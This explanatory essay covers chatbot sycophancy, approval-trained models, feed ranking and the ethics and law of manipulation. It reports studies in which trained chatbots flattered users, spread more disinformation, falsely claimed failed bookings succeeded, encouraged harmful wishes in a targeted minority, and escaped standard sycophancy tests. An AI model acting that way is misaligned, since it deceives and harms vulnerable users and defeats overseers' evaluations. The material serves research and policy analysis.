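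OpenAI's tests had shown that the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. If users' approval is part of both training and the final test, the test is likely to miss flaws that users approve of.

Besides being too positive, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, according to the second account. If someone writes that their sister has betrayed them, a sycophantic chatbot may agree that she is unforgivable. The user may be grateful for the support, even though the reply is negative. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot more positive towards its user but more negative about other people.

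### Measuring flattery

Tests of sycophancy differ in what they count. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three of them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a fourth, called SycoDrift:

| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Disputes a correct answer about maths or medicine | Giving up the correct answer for a wrong one |
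| Perez | Describes their background and views, then asks which side the model supports | Taking the user's side |
| ELEPHANT | Asks for personal advice or makes a statement with a built-in assumption | Comforting the user, avoiding direct advice or accepting the assumption |
| SycoDrift | Makes a claim that needs correction or qualification | Failing to challenge it |

The same model can score very differently on different sycophancy tests. Yang and colleagues found that the finished version of SmolLM3, a small open model, scored 43% on SycEval, 92% on the Perez test and 75% on ELEPHANT. Someone who has lost their job may need comfort, so a high ELEPHANT score is not as clearly bad as a high SycEval score. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

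When given no information about the user, the 14 models tested on SycoDrift failed to challenge doubtful claims between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best result was close to zero, so frequent flattery by chatbots is avoidable. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) also found a low average level of sycophancy across 8,830 answers from Google's Gemini models. More sycophantic answers tended to be less truthful, but the same AI judge rated both qualities at once, so one rating may have influenced the other.

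In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear sign that newer models were more sycophantic. They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's arguments mostly supported whichever option the user already leaned towards, but on average the conversations still moved people away from that option, probably because the chatbot also gave them useful information.

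When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. This counts against the idea that users always reward more flattery. It is still consistent with OpenAI's account, because people who want help with an investment may dislike flattery they would welcome in a chat about their poetry.

### How much comes from user feedback?

People's votes favour agreeable answers, but often only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, with no difference in the rest. Agreement was often warranted, since many users had said something true.

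The preference was stronger in some cases where agreement does harm. When Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or their relationships, the gap between the two figures grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. In another dataset, from annotators in five countries, the gap for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points, so they slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. A developer who trains on votes could therefore get a more or less sycophantic chatbot depending on who votes and which topics they vote on.

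Yang and colleagues question whether preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences, the models had already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Much of the sycophancy on the advice test appeared earlier, when the models learned to follow instructions from example answers. SmolLM3's ELEPHANT score, for instance, rose from 41% to 77% at that stage and then fell slightly.

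This is strong evidence that people's preferences don't explain all sycophancy. But none of the three models went through a stage like the GPT-4o update, in which a developer adds live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards of a finished chatbot. Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests that the two findings are compatible, because earlier training determines how often a chatbot flatters people to begin with, and the reward then determines whether it does so more or less often.

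Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness, and had a language model write grading rules for them. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained under these rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rules that favoured the opposite values.

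### When the audience is a crowd

Training on approval can also reward false information. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two posts about the same article. El and Zou trained the models on the posts that the majority preferred. A second method also trained them to predict what the audience members thought of each post.

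The second method had the largest effect on Qwen. After training, its posts beat the untrained version's 57.5% of the time, but the share that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the 188.6% increase reported in the paper's abstract. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80.

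Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. So the study doesn't show that training for approval always makes posts less truthful. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became more common with both models, rising from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen and from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama.

El and Zou did not measure whether the posts became more positive or negative. Like Han, they trained a model on preferred answers, but they rewarded posts that won over a crowd, while Han rewarded replies that pleased the person who had asked. If a crowd prefers alarming posts, the same kind of training could make a model's writing gloomier.

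The crowd in this study was GPT-4o-mini, a language model, so the results may partly reflect that model's preferences. El and Zou checked whether real people shared those preferences for sales pitches, another of their tasks, but not for social media posts. People chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time.

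## How unintended amplification differs from deliberate manipulation

A feed can become more cheerful because users like cheerful posts, because a manager decided it should, or because somebody bought 10,000 fake likes. The feed might look the same in all three cases, but only the last is obviously manipulation. Whether the others count depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

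### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion differs from manipulation because it offers reasons the person can think about, and coercion differs because the person knows that someone has taken away their other options. Manipulators can lie, but they can also play on guilt or on people's habit of following a crowd.

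On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts salads at eye level may be, since it relies on customers not noticing. Susser and colleagues add that the benefits of manipulation can sometimes justify it, so the cafeteria might still be right to put the salads there.

This definition needs someone who intends the influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted to cover AI systems that influence people in ways their designers never planned. They don't settle on one definition, but they identify four things that a definition might include. Their example of a recommender that draws people into a long video series shows how each would apply:

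| Feature | What it means | The video series |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people's behaviour or beliefs raises the system's reward in training | The reward rises with viewing time |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how to raise its reward | It reliably picks series that viewers feel they have invested too much time in to quit |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Viewers think they are simply interested |
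| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | Viewers lose sleep over a series they don't enjoy |

Carroll and colleagues stress that "intent" in this sense doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and that it doesn't excuse the designers.

Together, the two accounts suggest five questions about any system that favours cheerful or gloomy material: who chose the bias, whether they knew about it, whether they disclosed it, whether it bypasses people's judgement, and whom it harms.

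### A tilt that nobody chose

Suppose engineers train a recommender to predict likes, and users like cheerful photos. Those photos will rise in the feed, although nobody chose to promote them and nobody may have noticed. This doesn't obviously bypass anyone's judgement either, since a person who likes a photo has at least decided to press the button. For Susser and colleagues, this is not manipulation, because nobody intends it.

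Viewing time is a harder case, because people may stare at things they would rather not see. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that recommenders have learned to recognise posts that make people angry and to promote them because they hold attention. But they accept that supply and demand could also explain why such posts spread.

Much depends on whether the system maximizes likes today or over many visits. Suppose post A would earn 1 like today. Post B would earn only 0.8, but it would change the user's tastes so that the feed earns an extra 0.1 likes on each of the next five visits. A recommender that maximizes today's likes picks A, while one that maximizes total likes over all six visits picks B, which is worth 1.3. The second recommender therefore has an incentive to change the user's tastes, whereas the first only responds to the tastes the user already has.

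Carroll and colleagues report that several platforms seemed to be considering systems that optimise over longer periods, partly to reduce clickbait. They warn that this could make manipulation more likely and harder to detect. Even without such a system, a company that repeatedly adjusts its software to raise profits might end up selecting the versions that change users most profitably.

### A tilt that a company knows about

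Executives have sometimes acknowledged that people react more to unpleasant material. In a 2018 post quoted by Social Media Today, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people left unchecked "will engage disproportionately with more sensationalist and provocative content". A company that knows this is responsible for how it then acts.

Facebook kept counting angry reactions until September 2020, although its data scientists had linked them to misinformation in 2019. The company wanted activity, which brought anger with it, but it may never have wanted anger for its own sake. That would not rule out manipulation for the philosopher Marcia Baron, whose view Carroll and colleagues describe. She argues that manipulation requires only an intention to achieve some aim and recklessness about how to achieve it.

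A company that knows its feed favours some kinds of content isn't always reckless to leave it that way. If it found that its feed favoured baby photos, asked users about it and learned that they were delighted, it would have a good reason not to change the feed. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when the company hides evidence that users object to what the feed favours or suffer from it.

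### Positivity as a stated policy

Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, says that it favours positive material. Its *California AB-587 Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 describes "deliberate decisions to build a more positive place online". The company may ban lawful content that doesn't fit this aim, or leave it up but keep it out of search results and recommendations.

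Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, told Marketplace that the company decided to "tune for positivity" instead of view time, and to give more weight to signs of what users want to see. In Marioni (2025), *The decision that tanked Pinterest's stock*, Ready compares viewing time to drivers slowing down to look at a car accident, most of whom would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another. Ready (2026), in *Pinterest CEO*, still describes using AI to promote well-being as an alternative to provoking people.

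Pinterest also has a commercial motive, and Ready says so: "There's a good business in positivity." eMarketer's *Pinterest positions itself as a ‘positive platform’ as study finds positivity pays* describes research in which people found the same advertisement twice as trustworthy on a platform they considered positive. But a profit motive doesn't make a policy covert or manipulative, just as a magazine that prints only recipes isn't manipulating readers who wanted political news.

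Pinterest's policy is easy to discover, but users can't easily tell which posts it has kept from them. Ready's evidence that the policy works is mostly about growth, such as the large share of young users, and growth doesn't show that users feel better.

Elon Musk announced a similar aim for X on 4 January 2025. In posts reproduced by Social Media Today, he promised to promote "more informational/entertaining content" and complained of too much negativity, which he said increased the time users spent on X but not their "unregretted user time". Only 15 months earlier, he had said that X's algorithm was meant to optimise the time people spent there, according to Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023).

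Maximising total time and maximising unregretted time can favour different feeds. Suppose a user spends 30 minutes on X with one feed and regrets 12 of them, but would spend 25 minutes with another and regret 3. The first feed produces more total time, but the second produces more unregretted time, 22 minutes compared with 18. X can record total time automatically, but it would have to ask users what they regret or guess.

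Musk's announcement of a tilt toward positive content on X doesn't prove that the algorithm changed. MediaPost's *Musk Pushes Positive, Entertaining Content In X Algorithm 'Tweak'* notes that he had asked users a week earlier to post more positive material, which suggests that he hoped to change more than the algorithm. Any adjustment may also have been short-lived. In January 2026, according to LexisNexis, Musk's company xAI said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. X's later code contained a rule called "negativity", but it was not in use.

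### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook deliberately changed the emotional content of people's feeds without telling them. The experiment involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results.

Software classed a friend's post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. It then left some positive posts out of some users' feeds, and some negative posts out of others'. Depending on the user, each post of the chosen kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages. Two control groups had a similar number of posts left out at random.

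The researchers then looked at what people wrote:

| Posts reduced | Change in positive words | Change in negative words | Total words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | 99.7% |

The points are percentages of all the words a person wrote. People who posted that week wrote about 200 words each on average, so a fall of 0.1 points means one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest difference was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the 0.2 that statisticians often call small.

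The effects are real but tiny, and the study found no sign that either positive or negative emotion was more contagious than the other. It measured words, which may not match feelings. Someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may have fewer occasions to write "congratulations". The fall in total words is easier to see, and a company that wants activity therefore has a reason to keep cheerful posts in the feed.

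Fortune's *Facebook legally toys with users' emotions in the name of science* (2014) reports that Kramer, who worked at Facebook, explained the study's purpose after its results caused an outcry. He said the researchers wanted to examine the common worry that friends' positive posts make people feel "negative or left out", and that they were also concerned about the effects of friends' negative posts.

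The dispute was mostly about consent. According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell University, where the other two researchers were based, had decided that its ethics rules for human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company did not have to follow the usual federal rules, but was concerned that the study may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

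Facebook's defenders can point out that the company was always testing changes to its ranking, and that users didn't consent to each test either. It would be odd to let a company make a million people sadder by accident but not let it study whether it was doing so. Critics can reply that this experiment was designed to change people's emotional expression, so people had more reason to expect a choice. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites scholars on both sides, but holds that the experiment manipulated and harmed its participants.

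The experiment fits most of Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. The researchers acted intentionally, and users couldn't easily have noticed that posts were missing. It is less clear that the researchers exploited a weakness in anyone's decision-making, since they were studying moods rather than trying to change what people did. The average harm must have been very small, but a small average doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed.

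Susser and colleagues argue that the deepest harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices. Klenk and Hancock (2019), one of whom was among the experimenters, reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They conclude that anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence of it. Their argument shows only that a loss of autonomy doesn't follow from the definition of manipulation, so manipulation may still be harmful.

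### Faked approval

Bought likes and networks of fake accounts are the clearest case of manipulation. The manipulator is usually the buyer, rather than the platform or its users. The buyer chooses which post to promote, knows the approval is fake, and has to hide that fact for the manipulation to work.

Fake likes can mislead readers directly. Susser and colleagues list the "bandwagon effect" among the weaknesses that manipulators exploit, and Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment with false up-votes shows how effective exploiting this effect can be.

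Bought likes can distort what a recommender promotes. Suppose a post has 20 likes from 1,000 views, a rate of 2%. If 50 fake accounts then view and like it, the recorded rate rises to 6.7%. A recommender that doesn't filter out the fake activity will rate the post as more than three times as appealing and show it to more people, some of whom will add real likes. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders can't usually inflate ratings themselves. In this case, the buyer inflates them and uses the recommender to reach more people.

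Coordination by real people is harder to judge. If 500 members of a fan club agree to like a singer's new video, each like may be sincere, but other people may mistake the likes for 500 independent opinions. The club could easily remove most of the deception by announcing the campaign.

Deliberate manipulation does not favour positive material in particular. Someone who can buy likes for a wedding video can buy them for an angry political post at the same price. Faked approval can make a feed seem to reflect public taste, whether the feed leans positive or negative.

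### A chatbot that learned to manipulate

The hardest case is harmful, covert influence that the designers never asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get approval from users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like its best-rated replies and less like its worst-rated ones.

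| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

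The original chatbot had safety training and behaved well in nearly all these conversations, except some about advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

To test whether this happens only when most users reward bad advice, Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users reward sound advice. The rest were "gameable", meaning a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

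Suppose, as a simplification, that 2% of users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of caution. A chatbot that is always cautious gets approval 98% of the time, and one that always encourages gets it 2% of the time. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and give each the response it approves of gets approval every time. The extra two percentage points are a small reward, but nothing in the training signal penalizes the behavior that earns them.

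Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Even a chatbot that encouraged harm in every conversation with a gameable user would do so in only 2 out of 100 conversations overall, and in none if the test questions lacked the clues that identify such users.

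No real people took part in the study, which is the obvious objection to it. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic because its users had good experiences after doing something harmful. The gameable users in the therapy setting also had backgrounds that suggested gullibility, which made them easy to identify, although the researchers report that the targeting still appeared without that hint.

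Their main reply is that the result holds even if typical users don't behave like the simulated ones. It is enough that a few people sometimes reward replies that are bad for them, perhaps because the harm comes later or they can't see what the chatbot did. Most people would thank a chatbot for a booking if they couldn't tell that the booking had failed. Repeating the study on real people would be expensive and, in settings like these, hard to justify ethically.

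Real feedback is also much scarcer than simulated feedback. If 2% of users were gameable and, like Meta AI's users, gave hearts to one reply in a thousand, a million replies would get only about 20 hearts from them. That may be too few for a chatbot to learn from, but a billion replies would get 20,000. Scarce feedback would probably slow this kind of learning more than prevent it.

Studies of real people support parts of the finding. Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites later work by Shen and colleagues, who found that chatbots with hidden incentives could change people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. Because the researchers chose those incentives, the study shows that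 such influence can work on people, but it doesn't show that training on approval produces it.

Training on real users' approval has produced milder problems, including P[Love]'s needless goodbyes and, in part, GPT-4o's flattery. Neither case shows a model targeting a vulnerable minority. But Han and colleagues reported averages across Meta AI's users, and a change that affected only 2% of them would barely move an average.

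Whether the simulated chatbot manipulated anyone depends on the definition. Susser and colleagues require an intention, but the training rewarded only approval. The case for calling it manipulation is strong under the features Carroll and colleagues use, because the chatbot had an incentive, acted on it reliably with susceptible users, hid what it was doing and encouraged harm.

The researchers also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and often expressed a willingness to deceive. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so Williams and colleagues don't treat it as proof of intent.

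### Does intent matter?

Intent matters for blame. An engineer who overlooks a flaw in the reward is less blameworthy than one who sets out to exploit lonely people. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent is also too broad, as Carroll and colleagues argue. A system that tries random actions during training might covertly harm one person and never do it again, and "accident" seems a better word for that than "manipulation".

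But intent matters much less to the person affected. Someone who starts taking drugs again after a chatbot's encouragement is harmed just as much if the company only wanted a thumbs-up. Developers can also change the reward without establishing anyone's intent. And if only deliberate bias counted, a company would have a reason not to audit its feed, since it can't intend a bias it has never looked for.

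Existing laws differ on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, though courts treat it as important evidence. It seems reasonable to use intent to decide how severely to punish a company, and effects to decide whether it has to change its system.

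### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act takes some account of both unintended amplification and deliberate manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

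Although the word "purposefully" seems to make intent a requirement again, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, suggests reading it as requiring a systematic pattern of behaviour, which doesn't require the system to reason as a human does. Under the Act's preamble, a company also need not have intended the harm. A developer whose chatbot behaved like Williams's might therefore break the law even if it wanted only approval. An ordinary feed with too many wedding photos almost certainly wouldn't break it, because it would be hard to show either an impaired decision or significant harm.

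The European Commission published guidelines on the EU AI Act's bans in February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under these guidelines, the bans apply to any kind of AI system, so recommenders have no general exemption. The guidelines also state that companies should not release systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a banned way. They are not binding, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually. Ranking posts by predicted likes is therefore not illegal in itself, but a particular system that does so could be.

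The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had yet announced any action under Article 5. An amendment that year added two bans concerning sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation still stands.

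For feeds, the Digital Services Act may matter more, because its duties apply even without manipulation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must regularly assess the systemic risks from their services, including their recommenders, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being and to public debate. The platforms must also explain the main factors in their recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

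Unintended amplification can fall under these duties, since the law requires the company to look for risks it didn't intend. But the duties concern harm, and no rule requires a feed to contain the same mix of happy and sad posts as a chronological one. If a platform builds a chatbot into its service, both laws can apply.

### Can a cheerful tilt do harm?

A feed that leans towards good news is probably often harmless, but one risk is that people miss warnings. Suppose three friends each post that a medicine is contaminated, and a platform hides negative posts at the rates Facebook used in its experiment. A user would miss all three posts 0.1% of the time if each had a 10% chance of being hidden, and 73% of the time if each had a 90% chance. A mild tilt may therefore do little harm where people have several sources, while a strong one could be dangerous.

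A second risk is false reassurance, which is more serious with chatbots because people ask them about their own problems. The simulated booking assistant that falsely claimed success gave its users the news they wanted, and they would discover the truth at the airport. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmer models made more errors suggests that chatbots can give false reassurance without learning to lie.

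A cheerful feed might also pressure people to seem happy, or make them feel that everyone else is happy. Facebook's experiment gives some evidence against the second worry. When people saw fewer positive posts, their own writing became slightly less positive, the opposite of what we'd expect if friends' happiness were making them miserable. But people can write "so happy for you!" while feeling left out, and a one-week study is weak evidence about the effects of comparing yourself with others for years.

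The pressure to seem happy is less well tested. If likes go mainly to cheerful posts, people who write about an illness or a lost job may get little response and stop writing about it. Lindström and colleagues found that people post sooner when they get more likes, which makes this plausible. Friends of the people who stopped would then see a happier feed and might not know that anyone needed help.

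The table applies the five questions to each case.

| Case | Who chose the tilt? | Did they know? | Did they disclose it? | Does it bypass judgement? | Whom could it harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommender follows users' reactions | Nobody | Perhaps not | No | Usually little, but more if it relies on viewing time | Users who miss other posts |
| A company finds the tilt and keeps it | Nobody at first, then the company | Yes | Sometimes | As above | As above, but the company can foresee it |
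| Pinterest's positivity policy | Pinterest | Yes | Yes, but not which posts it holds back | Little | People who need unwelcome news |
| Musk's announcement about X | Musk, if X carried it out | Yes | The aim, in advance | Little | People who need unwelcome news |
| Facebook's experiment | The researchers | Yes | Only afterwards | Probably, since users couldn't notice the missing posts | Perhaps a few vulnerable users |
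| Bought likes | The buyer | Yes | No | Yes | Readers, and people whose posts lose their place |
| Williams's simulated chatbot | Nobody, though the reward encouraged it | A real developer might not | No | Yes | The susceptible minority |
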